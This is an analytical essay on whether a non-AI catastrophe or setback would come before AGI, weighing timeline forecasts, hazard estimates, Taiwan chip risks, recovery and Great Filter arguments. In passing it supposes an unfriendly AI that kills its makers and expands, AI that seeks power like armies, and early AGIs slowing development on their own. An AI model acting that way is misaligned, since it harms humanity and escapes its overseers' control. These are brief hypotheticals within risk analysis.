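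The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects a longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming it arrived by then, the median date was 2050, about 24 years away. That condition excludes futures in which AGI arrives after 2100 or a catastrophe prevents it.

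The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, expects a much shorter period before AGI. It forecasts when there will be an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added new methods and reached slightly earlier dates.

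Their simplest method starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's central guesses are that programmers now work twice as fast with AI, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. That points to the spring of 2028. The present speed-up is uncertain. The AI Futures Project cites an Anthropic staff survey with an average estimate of fourfold and a study that found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. But starting from 1.2 would delay the Automated Coder by only about a year. The doubling time matters more, since raising it to ten months would push the date to early 2030.

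An Automated Coder is not AGI, which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and expects to come later. Its forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This suits the race model fairly well, because *a* should be the hazard of AGI in a world that no catastrophe has yet interrupted. But it leaves out deliberate delay, which would make *a* smaller.

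Several forecasts moved again in November 2026. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there, as measured by well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Kokotajlo now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), agrees that forecast dates should move closer, but puts the chance of AI fully automating AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

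Outsiders cannot properly check METR's conclusion because Anthropic withheld the most important data as proprietary. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) also presents evidence pointing the other way. He argues that the tests behind many forecasts favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, while real research is messier. He finds that the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80 per cent reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Naam had little data from Anthropic, so he and METR may be describing different companies. Together, their findings are compatible with AGI arriving next year or in the 2040s.

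### Putting in the numbers

The table covers AGI dates six and 24 years away, which match the medians for the harder Metaculus question and the expert panel respectively. For each date, it gives the probability that an existential catastrophe comes first, assuming either that AGI arrives exactly then or that it has a constant yearly hazard with that date as its median. This hazard, *a*, is 11.6 per cent a year for a six-year median and 2.9 per cent for a 24-year median.

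| Source of *h* | *h* per year | Exactly 6 years | Median 6 years | Exactly 24 years | Median 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, all causes except AI | 0.09% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Tournament experts, total minus AI | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Superforecasters, total minus AI | 0.008% | 0.05% | 0.07% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Superforecasters, named risks only | 0.001% | 0.007% | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.04% |

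The superforecasters have two rows because their answers for separate risks don't add up to their total. Subtracting AI from the total leaves about 0.6 per cent by 2100 for everything else. But the medians for pathogens, nuclear war and natural disasters, listed by Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, sum to only 0.09 per cent. The tournament asked for the total separately, so forecasters may have included dangers that had no question of their own. The gap may also arise because medians of separate questions need not add up to the median of the total. Subtraction therefore gives only a rough figure, and the risk their views imply could be several times lower.

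Ord warned that each of the estimates behind his row could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), Aird thought even this margin surprisingly narrow for such a speculative subject. If all the estimates were off by that much in the same direction, the chance of a catastrophe before AGI could be as low as 0.7 per cent or as high as 6.4 per cent, assuming AGI arrives in exactly 24 years. Aird also pointed out that Ord's one in 50 for "other" human-made risks covers permanent dystopias and hostile aliens as well as nanotechnology. A dystopia would be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, but its rulers might well go on to build AGI, so Ord's *h* somewhat overstates the risk of catastrophes that could stop AI from arriving.

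A late arrival of AGI, however, would make an earlier catastrophe more likely. If the expert panel is right that there is a 20 per cent chance of no AGI before 2100, then in those futures there are another 74 years in which one of Ord's hazards could occur. Counting them raises the probability that a catastrophe comes first from about 2.2 to about 3 per cent by 2100, and more after that.

Before AGI arrives, a disaster that humanity survives is much more likely than extinction. The superforecasters' median estimates were a 3.85 per cent chance that by 2050 a disaster would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 0.73 per cent chance that AI would cause such a disaster. Excluding disasters caused by AI, the chance works out to about 2.7 per cent over 24 years, roughly fourteen times the figure for extinction.

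### Do the hazards stay constant?

Few people who study these risks think *h* is constant. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, separates "state risks", such as nuclear war, which build up for as long as humanity is exposed to them, from "step risks", which arrive with a new technology. From Ord's figures, McAleese calculates that the state risks total only about 0.003 per cent a year, or 0.07 per cent over 24 years. Nearly all the rest of Ord's total comes from engineered pathogens and from technologies still immature or unforeseen.

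For those technologies, the order of invention matters more than the number of years. If AGI arrives in six years, most of the inventions in Ord's "unforeseen" category probably won't exist yet, and some may need AGI to invent them, so the 0.5 per cent in the table would be too high. Engineered pathogens are the main exception, because the relevant biology is already advancing.

The tournament gives some evidence on timing, since forecasters estimated the risks by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Without AI, the superforecasters' estimates imply an extinction risk of about 0.001 per cent a year up to 2030, 0.013 per cent from then until 2050 and 0.007 per cent afterwards. With these rates, the probability that extinction precedes AGI falls from 0.05 to about 0.03 per cent if AGI is six years away, and rises from 0.2 to nearly 0.3 per cent if it is 24 years away. The superforecasters' yearly probability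 of a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity stays about level until 2050, but their yearly probability of extinction from nuclear weapons more than triples.

The result changes far more if the hazard grows exponentially. Suppose that *h* is 0.09 per cent a year today and doubles every two years, the pace at which Shovelain and Turchin expect access to dangerous technology to spread. If AGI is six years away, the probability that a catastrophe comes first is 1.8 per cent. A ten-year delay to AGI would raise that probability to 50 per cent, and an 18-year delay would raise it to almost 100 per cent.

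However, that assumption does not fit Ord's estimate of about 9 per cent for the whole century, which it starts from. A hazard that began at 0.09 per cent and kept doubling would exceed that total within about ten years. If *h* doubles every decade while the century's total stays at 9 per cent, most of the risk falls near 2120 and only about 0.04 per cent in the next 24 years. Rising hazards make an early catastrophe more likely only if today's hazard is close to the century's average.

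Shovelain and Turchin also try a version in which each dangerous tool becomes more powerful as it spreads. With their illustrative starting values, the modelled probability of catastrophe rises from about 2 per cent to near certainty during 2022. They offer the dates only as examples, and the result depends heavily on starting values that nobody has measured. They also count unaligned AI among the dangerous technologies, so their curve does not describe *h* alone.

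Ord's figure for the century may also assume that AI arrives partway through and changes the risks that follow. McAleese argues that a superintelligence with good goals could remove most other risks. If forecasters expect that, their whole estimate covers the years before it arrives. If Ord's 9 per cent covers only the next 40 years, the annual hazard in those years is 0.23 per cent, and the probability of a catastrophe before AGI rises to 1.4 per cent if AGI is six years away and 5.3 per cent if it is 24 years away. But if AI makes pathogens or war more dangerous in the second half of the century, more of the 9 per cent belongs to the years after AGI, and the early hazard is lower than the century's average. Ord's table gives only one figure for the century, so we can't tell from it which adjustment is right.

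### Could AI progress itself bring on the other catastrophe?

The approach of AGI could itself raise *h*. Ord notes that biology has gained more from AI than perhaps any other science. When he wrote his book, biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins, and DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted 200 million. He thinks faster progress may expose new dangers sooner and leave less time to prepare for them. War could also become more likely, because a government that believed a rival was about to build AGI might attack first.

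In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on human-caused epidemics, the median expert expected a capable AI to multiply the yearly risk by five, which suggests a size for this effect. If all of *h* rises fivefold for the last three years before AGI, then with Ord's figures the probability of a catastrophe before AGI rises from 0.5 to 1.6 per cent if AGI is six years away, and from 2.2 to 3.2 per cent if it is 24 years away. The increase is about one percentage point in both cases, so it matters most when AGI is close. This is probably an overestimate, because the survey concerned much smaller epidemics and AI has no obvious way to multiply every other danger by five. AI could also strengthen defences, as some forecasters in the tournament argued.

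If AI progress raises both hazards by the same factor, the odds don't change, because *h* / (*h* + *a*) depends only on the ratio between them. The same holds if both fall by the same factor. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, lists things that might happen before AGI and notes an important exception. A general slowdown in research makes events such as a volcanic eruption more likely to precede AGI, but not new technologies, because they are delayed too. He built a tool for generating random futures from the list, but found that it left out the connections between entries. His remedy was to simulate five years at a time and revise every probability before continuing. The hazards in the race model also need revising as events occur, since a war or a breakthrough would change both *h* and *a*.

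### How large would *h* have to be?

The catastrophe is more likely than AGI to come first only if *h* exceeds *a*. If the median time to AGI is six years, *h* must be more than 11.6 per cent a year, nearly 130 times the hazard implied by Ord's figures. If the median is 24 years, *h* must be more than 2.9 per cent a year, about 32 times Ord's hazard and 360 times the hazard obtained by subtraction from the superforecasters' medians. At 2.9 per cent a year, humanity would have only about a 6 per cent chance of avoiding the catastrophe for a century. At Ord's hazard, the median time to AGI would have to be around 760 years for the two to be equally likely to come first.

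An earlier catastrophe becomes a serious possibility at a much lower hazard. If AGI is exactly 24 years away, a hazard about five times Ord's gives a one in ten chance that the catastrophe comes first. If AGI is six years away, the same chance requires a hazard about 19 times Ord's.

Some observations would justify a higher *h*. Laboratory trials might show that AI lets beginners reliably build viruses, or a research group might get close to making a mirror bacterium. Climate scientists might find that a nuclear war would put far more soot into the upper atmosphere than they thought, while arsenals grew back towards their Cold War size. Each should raise *h* only to the extent that it makes extinction or permanent collapse more likely, not just a large disaster.

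The estimate would also rise if AGI came to look further away, for example if Naam's measure of real tasks leveled off or METR's researchers found no comparable acceleration at other companies. Doubling the expected wait roughly doubles the probability of an earlier catastrophe, as long as *h* is small. The estimate would rise most if AI became able to design dangerous organisms and then stalled well short of AGI, because *h* would stay high while *a* fell.

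## Would a catastrophe that people survive stop AI or only delay it?

A disaster could delay AI without killing many people, by closing the factories that make AI chips or frightening the investors who pay for them. Setbacks are therefore much more likely than extinction. The superforecasters' ratio of fourteen to one understates the difference because it covers only disasters that kill a tenth of humanity. A blockade of Taiwan might delay AI by years while killing far fewer people.

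Shovelain and Turchin suggest that catastrophic risk may limit itself. If dangerous technology spreads slowly, a smaller catastrophe may halt technological progress before a larger one becomes possible. If it spreads fast, many smaller catastrophes may strike at once and add up to a global one. They say their argument doesn't depend on whether civilisation later rebuilds, but rebuilding matters a great deal for unfriendly AI because the danger can return.

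### What AI development depends on

To train a leading AI system, a company needs advanced chips, electricity, skilled researchers and investors willing to commit money years in advance. Of these, the supply of chips is the most fragile. Taiwan makes roughly 60 per cent of the world's semiconductors and more than 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to Taiwanese foreign ministry figures cited in The Western Journal's *A China-Taiwan War Could Bring The Global Economy to Its Knees*. Chip factories depend on lithography machines to print the circuits, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the most advanced kind. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the worldwide total of these machines at about 150 in 2022. Each costs around $200 million and contains hundreds of thousands of components.

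A Chinese invasion of Taiwan could stop chip production there even if nobody bombed a factory. Mark Liu, then chairman of the chipmaker TSMC, warned that its plants would not work after an invasion because they need constant contact with foreign suppliers of materials, parts and software. Staff might also refuse to work, or someone might sabotage the equipment. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect production to move to Samsung, Intel and TSMC's foreign plants, but they expect the move to take several years because those plants would have no spare capacity and engineers would have to adapt each chip design to a new process.

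The United States is trying to reduce this dependence. TSMC is investing $265 billion in Arizona, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026), and President Trump has said he expects half of chip manufacturing to be in the United States by 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* says the new plants are unlikely to matter in time, partly because of shortages of labour and water. Nvidia's latest AI platform alone relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan. Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would stop Chinese companies from having advanced chips made abroad. If China no longer needed Taiwan's factories, a war might delay American AI much more than Chinese AI.

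A nuclear exchange could destroy data centres, power stations and chip factories all at once, and kill many AI researchers, who are concentrated around San Francisco and London. A severe pandemic would leave the machines intact but keep people away from them, and closed borders would delay shipments of parts. A depression would mainly cut funding. People kept inventing things in the 1930s, but US patent applications fell by more than 40 per cent and did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s.

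### How long would the delay last?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a way to estimate how long a chip shortage would delay AI. In its model, the length of task that AI can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth of computing power. If a war halved the growth of computing power for six years, AI would make three years' progress in that time and end up three years behind. The model assumes that researchers need ever more computing power to find better algorithms. If AI systems could improve their own software on the chips they already had, the delay would be shorter.

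It also matters whether a disaster interrupts the research or the supply of chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) analyses a laboratory that pauses while its computing power keeps growing. Suppose that computing power grows at a rate γ, the pause begins at time *z* and lasts δ, and the laboratory would otherwise have reached some milestone at *t*₀. It now reaches the milestone at *t*ₚ, where

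*e*^(γ*t*ₚ) = *e*^(γ*t*₀) + *e*^(γ*z*)(*e*^(γδ) − 1).

The last term is the research capacity lost in the pause. This loss is fixed, so the more computing power a laboratory has afterward, the faster it makes up the loss. If computing power keeps doubling every year during and after a two-year pause, a milestone that was three years away is delayed by only about five and a half months.

If research continues but computing power stops growing for two years and then resumes its old rate of growth, the same milestone arrives about 1.7 years late. So a pandemic that sent researchers home while the factories kept running could cause only a short delay. Losing the factories would delay the milestone by nearly the whole interruption, plus the time needed to rebuild them.

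### The Uncertain Future

In 2009 the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented The Uncertain Future, a web model that included disasters in a forecast of AI. *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) explains that forecasters tend to fix on one vivid story and neglect everything that might interrupt it. The model therefore made each user enter the chance of disruption separately.

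Users estimated the chance, in any year up to 2070, that a nuclear war would set back progress towards human-level AI by decades or centuries. They then did the same for all other disasters, including engineered plagues, economic collapse and a world dictatorship that restricted technology. Beside each question the site listed published claims, many of which users could load as numbers. For nuclear war, one was the Stanford professor Martin Hellman's estimate of 1 per cent a year. For other disasters, the site converted the astronomer Martin Rees's even odds for the century into a central rate of 0.5 per cent a year, or about 26 per cent over the model's sixty years. It converted Richard Heinberg's prediction that oil production would soon peak and end technological development into a starting rate of 2 per cent a year, and the observation that the many past predictions of the end of the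 world were all wrong into 0.002 per cent.

These inputs differ by a factor of a thousand, and some are about extinction rather than delay. The site also described the outcome inconsistently. Its summary, *How your answers were used to produce the timeline above*, refers to "a catastrophe halting all scientific progress", which is much worse than losing a few decades.

The arithmetic was simple. According to *A8 Math*, the model turned a user's answers for 2010 and 2070 into a yearly rate that changed smoothly between them, and worked out the chance that each kind of disaster had happened by a given year. It then combined the two as independent events:

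P(either) = P(nuclear) + P(other) − P(nuclear) × P(other).

*A10 Math* applies the same step to disaster and AI. If a user gave disaster a 30 per cent chance by 2070 and AI a 50 per cent chance, the chance that at least one had happened was 65 per cent. That total does not account for which came first. The user's estimates put both before 2070 in 15 per cent of futures, but if the disaster came first, AI should have been delayed by decades or never arrived.

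The model could not show any of this because it stopped at the first disaster, at the arrival of AI or in 2070, whichever came first. A disaster that caused a thirty-year setback therefore ended the calculation in the same way as one that caused a three-thousand-year setback. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledges that treating the inputs as independent was unrealistic, but the early stop is the bigger limitation for a study of setbacks.

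### Could setbacks keep AGI away until 2043?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made a more detailed estimate in 2023. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Sanders at OpenAI. They defined "transformative AGI" as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They multiplied ten probabilities to get a 0.4 per cent chance of it arriving by 2043. Five concern the technology, and the other five are the chances of avoiding events that would derail it.

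| Derailment | Chance of avoiding it, by 2043 | By 2100 | Reasoning for 2043 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 70% | 90% | AGI would threaten jobs and national security, so governments may act |
| Delay caused by AI | 90% | 95% | Early AGIs might advise people to slow down, or slow the work themselves |
| War | 70% | 90% | A 40% chance of severe war, with a 75% chance that it delays AGI past the deadline |
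| Pandemics | 90% | 95% | A 5% chance of derailment by a natural pandemic and 5% by an engineered one |
| Depression | 95% | 98% | A 10% chance of a depression, half of which would delay AGI past the deadline |

The estimate for war rests mostly on a forecast about Taiwan. In 2021 six superforecasters gave a median 14 per cent chance that a conflict there would kill at least 100 people within five years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders extended this to 36 per cent over fifteen years. They chose a slightly higher figure for severe war because they thought a country close to AGI might provoke its rivals into attacking. For engineered pandemics, they scaled Ord's estimate for the century down to 0.6 per cent over twenty years, then multiplied it by ten, guessing that a pandemic that derails AGI is ten times as likely as one that kills everyone. They also looked at other forecasts before choosing 5 per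 cent.

Multiplying the five chances gives a 38 per cent chance of avoiding every derailment. This is correct only if each figure is estimated on the condition that the earlier dangers have not occurred, and the figure for depressions doesn't seem to be. It is based on one depression in about 200 years of American history, with no allowance for depressions that a war or pandemic would cause. Yet the list of ways a pandemic could delay AGI includes recession. A war over Taiwan would probably also cause a depression, and perhaps new restrictions on AI.

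If the five dangers overlapped completely, so that the smaller ones occurred only in futures where a larger one did too, the chance of avoiding them all would be 70 per cent. But the final forecast would rise only from 0.4 to 0.7 per cent. Even with no derailments, it would be about 1.1 per cent. The forecast is low mainly because of the technical estimates, above all the 16 per cent chance that AGI could replace a worker for less than $25 an hour.

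"Derailment" here also means only that AGI misses a deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected that if transformative AGI arrived by 2043, it would probably come in the last five years, so even a short delay could push it past that date. Their combined estimate of the chance that war, pandemic or depression prevents AGI falls from 40 per cent by 2043 to 16 per cent by 2100, although the period is about four times as long. They explain that a disaster could delay AGI by decades and AGI could still arrive before the century ends.

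Nobody can score the forecast until 2043, but progress since 2023 counts against it. The forecast rests partly on doubt that early AI would greatly speed up technological progress, but METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is already speeding up AI research. Those findings concern only software, and the outcome it forecasts also requires cheap, capable robots. The forecast is a poor guide to when AI becomes dangerous, since a superintelligence that set out to destroy humanity would not need to be cheaper than human workers.

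The paper advises readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to reduce its derailment figures substantially. Its 40 per cent chance of severe war, spread evenly over the period, comes to about 14 per cent in six years. That is probably too high, because it includes an upward adjustment for AGI and no such war had begun by the autumn of 2026. But it is more than twenty-five times the chance of an existential catastrophe over six years at Ord's hazard rate, so it would still be larger if cut to a tenth.

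### Would the survivors rebuild?

A nuclear war or pandemic that killed most of humanity could delay AI for centuries. If 99 per cent of people died, about 80 million would remain, roughly the population of Germany. They would still have domesticated crops, many books and tools, and ruined cities full of refined metal. They would also know that electricity, vaccines and computers are possible, and could copy much of what earlier generations had to discover.

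The main argument against recovery is that earlier generations have used up the resources that were easiest to reach. Shovelain and Turchin mention Nell Watson's term "W-risks" for catastrophes after which this depletion may prevent civilisation from restarting. The argument is stronger for fuel than for metal, because burning coal destroys it while mining copper only moves it. Survivors could use wood, water and wind instead of coal, but would find it harder to make steel and cement in large quantities. This might slow a second industrial revolution a good deal without preventing it.

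Lost institutions and skills may be a more serious obstacle to AI in particular. Much of what chip engineers know comes from practice and is not in any manual, and the machines they use depend on specialist suppliers in many countries. Existing chips would wear out, and a population of 80 million, most of them busy growing food, could hardly support an industry that now sells to billions. Germany and Japan rebuilt quickly after 1945, but they could trade with countries whose industries were intact, and after a worldwide collapse there might be no such countries.

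If the survivors did rebuild, they would very probably face the same AI problem, because the argument from self-improvement applies in any century. They might also have less time to prepare. About 75 years passed between the invention of the transistor and capable language models, but if the research papers survived, a later civilisation could use the old algorithms almost as soon as it had enough chips. It would also inherit the warnings and safety research, and could write its laws before it had the chips, but whether it would is guesswork.

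A simple model shows how much depends on recovery. Suppose that each civilisation has a probability *q* of collapsing before it builds AGI, and that survivors rebuild with probability *r*. The probability that someone eventually builds AGI is then

(1 − *q*) / (1 − *qr*).

With a *q* of 20 per cent and an *r* of 90 per cent, AGI eventually arrives in almost 98 per cent of futures. If survivors rebuild only half the time, it still arrives in 89 per cent. The true figure would be lower if each collapse used up resources and made the next recovery harder.

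A setback could become permanent if fuel were too scarce for industry to return, if the population stayed too small to support specialised trades, or if the same weapons or pathogens kept destroying attempts to rebuild. But a setback that permanently ruled out industrial society would be an existential catastrophe and would belong in *h*, along with extinction. Survivors could also recover fully and decide never to build AGI, but then their protection would come from that decision and last only as long as they kept to it.

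## What do humanity's survival so far and the absence of visible aliens tell us?

Nearly every figure for *h* so far is somebody's judgement. Two facts might serve as a check: no technology has yet destroyed humanity, and astronomers have found no sign of another civilisation. Some writers think the absence of visible aliens makes an AI catastrophe less likely than a plague or a nuclear war.

### Eighty years with nuclear weapons

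People have lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years. If the annual risk of a nuclear war that destroyed humanity were *p*, the chance of surviving that period would be (1 − *p*)^80, which is 92 per cent if *p* is 0.1 per cent and 45 per cent if *p* is 1 per cent. Survival is therefore only about twice as likely at the lower risk. Someone who began by thinking the two values of *p* equally probable should now give the lower one a probability of about 67 per cent.

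Humanity's survival so far counts against very high risks, since at 5 per cent a year the chance of 80 safe years would be under 2 per cent. But it cannot settle the disputes forecasters actually have. Ord's estimate of the risk from all causes except AI implies a 93 per cent chance of 80 safe years, and the superforecasters' estimate implies a 99 per cent chance. It would take more than 3,600 safe years for survival to favour the superforecasters' estimate by 20 to 1. Much of Ord's total also comes from technologies that don't exist yet and so have no track record.

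Smaller disasters have a longer history. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt counted 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1 per cent of humanity within a decade, which implies a chance of about 2 per cent a year. All were wars, famines or epidemics. Events that killed a tenth of humanity were about ten times rarer. If events that killed everyone were ten times rarer again, the yearly chance of extinction would be 0.02 per cent, which lies between the superforecasters' figure and Ord's. This agreement is weak evidence, because nothing in the data came close to killing everyone.

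Steinhardt also argues that new technology in general is no reason to put the risk far above the historical rate, since people have invented a great deal without directly causing a disaster on this scale. He worries about inventions that resemble past causes of mass death. Engineered pathogens copy themselves, as natural ones do. AI can copy itself too, and it might coordinate and seek power as armies do.

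### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that estimates based on past frequencies are systematically too low for catastrophes that leave no one alive, because nobody remains to look back on them. The "shadow" is the set of histories that no one survives to observe.

In their example, a supervolcano has a 50 per cent chance of erupting in each period, and people have a 10 per cent chance of surviving an eruption. Each period therefore has a 50 per cent chance of no eruption and a 5 per cent chance of an eruption that people survive. Survivors will find eruptions in about one period in eleven (5 out of 55). The true chance is 5.5 times as high, so it may seem that survivors should multiply the rate they observe by 5.5.

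Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion because it ignores the evidence from survival itself. Suppose people look back on eleven periods and find one eruption. Given that they survived, this finding is about four times as likely if the true chance of an eruption in each period is one in two as if it is one in eleven. But surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as likely if the chance is one in eleven. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour one in eleven by about 70 to 1.

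The general formula shows why the correction disappears. If *p* is the chance of an eruption and *q* the chance of surviving one, the probability of *k* eruptions in *n* periods, all of them survived, is

C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*) *q*^*k*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to place *k* eruptions in *n* periods. The factor *q*^*k* doesn't contain *p*, so it cannot favour one value of *p* over another. The best estimate is *k*/*n*, just as it would be for a coin that came up heads *k* times in *n* tosses.

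Thomas also imagines a Martian who was never in danger and who studies Earth's history. Unlike people on Earth, she could have discovered that a volcano had killed everyone there. But she has the same facts about eruptions as they do, so he thinks they should all reach the same estimate. This depends on a view, which he acknowledges is controversial, about how people should reason from their own existence. His argument still seems the stronger one, since what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could have had different evidence.

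The dispute hardly matters for nuclear weapons. Even if the shadow completely cancelled the evidence of survival, it would remove only two-to-one evidence for a risk of 0.1 per cent over one of 1 per cent. The dispute matters much more for natural disasters. Thomas discusses a calculation by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall in which 200,000 years of human survival favour a yearly extinction risk of one in 100 million over one of seven in 100,000 by about a million to one.

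*Crosspost anthropic shadow geopolitics* extends the idea into the future, forecasting that by the early 2030s a disaster short of extinction will delay AGI by years or decades. The disaster would probably be an AI-linked bioterror attack that makes machine intelligence taboo or a war over Taiwan. If AGI would kill everyone, anyone alive afterwards will find that something prevented it, but that does not make such a disaster any more likely beforehand. Similarly, everyone who survives a round of Russian roulette finds that the chamber was empty, but this does not change the odds they faced before pulling the trigger.

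### Near-misses

In 1979 screens at four American command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the raw data from the warning sensors, found no missiles, and discovered that the system was running a training simulation by mistake. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. In 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was more dangerous than any of these, because the two governments were close to war.

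Such episodes show that a nuclear war could start by mistake in several ways. The yearly risk from them is how often they happen multiplied by the chance that each ends in war. There have been four in 80 years, or one every 20 years, so the risk would be 0.5 per cent a year if each had a 10 per cent chance of ending in war, and 0.05 per cent if each had a 1 per cent chance. The probability of escaping all four is 66 per cent in the first case and 96 per cent in the second, so we can't tell from the escapes which is right. They do count against a 50 per cent chance, at which the world would have escaped all four only 6 per cent of the time. Thomas's method doesn't help here because it assumes we know how deadly each event is, which is the main unknown with near-misses.

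The 1979 alarm can also be read either as a near miss, because a false warning reached people who could have acted on it, or as a sign that safeguards worked, because routine checks caught the mistake. The list of cases is probably incomplete, since governments keep such incidents secret, often for decades.

Near-misses are evidence about the risk of war, and most wars would not cause extinction. Even if each near-miss had a 10 per cent chance of starting a war that killed a tenth of humanity, the yearly risk of extinction would be only about 0.03 per cent, based on the tournament experts' ratio of one extinction to fifteen such wars.

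### The Great Filter

The observable universe contains roughly 10²² stars, and none seems to have produced a civilisation that spread to Earth or visibly rebuilt its surroundings. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) lists the steps needed to produce one. A suitable planet must form, followed by reproducing molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled animals and tool-users. The tool-users must then survive long enough to colonise space. Since apparently nobody has completed the sequence, at least one step must be extremely improbable. Hanson calls this barrier the Great Filter.

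If the improbable steps are behind us, humanity has been very lucky and may have a long future. If the steps behind us were easy, something ahead stops almost every civilisation. In *The Great Filter*, Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) show how large the filter must be by giving each of eleven steps suggested by Hanson a 1 per cent chance. Multiplying these chances gives 10⁻²², or about one success among all those stars. One of the eleven steps is that a civilisation like ours does not destroy itself.

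Katja Grace applied the argument to AI in *SIA says AI is no big threat*. An unfriendly AI that killed its makers and then took over as much of the universe as it could reach would have passed the whole filter, which is whatever prevents large-scale expansion. Such AIs would be visible, or would already be here. A plague or nuclear war that killed everyone would leave nothing to see from another star, so it better explains why we see no aliens.

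How strongly the silence counts against AI depends on how many civilisations have reached our stage. If *N* of them were close enough to notice, and each had a chance *x* of producing an AI that expands, the chance of seeing nothing is (1 − *x*)^*N*. If *x* is 10 per cent and *N* is 100, that is about one in 38,000. If *N* is zero, we would see nothing whatever *x* is.

Catastrophes that leave nothing behind can explain the silence only if they are almost universal. If a million civilisations reached our stage and plagues destroyed a tenth of them, 900,000 would be left to expand. The silence can therefore support only the extreme idea that nearly every civilisation destroys itself, and is no reason to raise an estimate of the chance of an engineered plague from 3 to 6 per cent. Hanson considers it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million escapes nuclear war or ecological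 disaster at our stage, but even that would leave most of the filter unexplained.

Suppose that, before looking at the sky, someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that civilisations are extremely rare, a 49 per cent chance that they are common and often expand, and a 1 per cent chance that they are common but nearly always destroy themselves. The absence of visible aliens rules out the second possibility, so their estimate of the probability of near-universal self-destruction should rise from 1 to about 2 per cent.

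Grace reaches a much stronger conclusion with the self-indication assumption (SIA), the principle that a person's own existence favours hypotheses on which more people are in their position. If near-universal self-destruction implies a million times as many civilisations at our stage as the hypothesis that such civilisations are rare, SIA raises the 2 per cent to near certainty. Under a rival principle, the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of some class of observers. Grace argues that they should then strongly expect no AI explosion if the class includes AIs, and strongly expect one if it doesn't. SIA also favours the idea that people live in a computer simulation, because simulations could hold vast numbers of observers like them. In that case, what they see in the sky might not be evidence about real aliens. Philosophers have not agreed on a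 principle, and the argument deserves little weight in a forecast because its conclusion depends so heavily on which one is used.

### Other explanations for the silence

Hanson thinks most of the filter lies in the evolution of life and intelligence. Complex cells are the most popular candidate, according to Wilman and colleagues, because all plants, animals and fungi descend from a single ancestor that had them, although some biologists doubt that the step was so unusual. Simple life appeared fairly soon after Earth had oceans, but Hanson shows that this doesn't mean its origin was easy. In his example, someone has an hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the two hardest normally take 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases when all five open in time, each of those two takes about 14 minutes on average. People can only look back on a history in which every step succeeded, so a step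 that happened quickly may still have been very improbable.

The filter may be the accumulated odds of surviving in a dangerous universe, as *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) suggests, rather than one dramatic step. Alternatively, humanity might be early, since some civilisation has to come first. If either explanation is right, the absence of visible aliens is poor evidence about AI.

An AI might also destroy its makers and then never leave its own star system. *The dark planet why the Fermi paradox survives critique* argues that a superintelligence could find it more efficient to compute locally than to cross space. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) replies that the rational choice depends on the AI's goals, and that an AI that wanted to preserve knowledge or reduce risks to itself would have reason to send out probes. Hanson's argument about colonisation also applies,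 because a few exceptions would be enough to fill a galaxy. However, small probes could be very hard to see, and travel between stars may be impractical for anyone. An AI could easily be powerful enough to kill everyone on Earth and still be undetectable from the nearest star.

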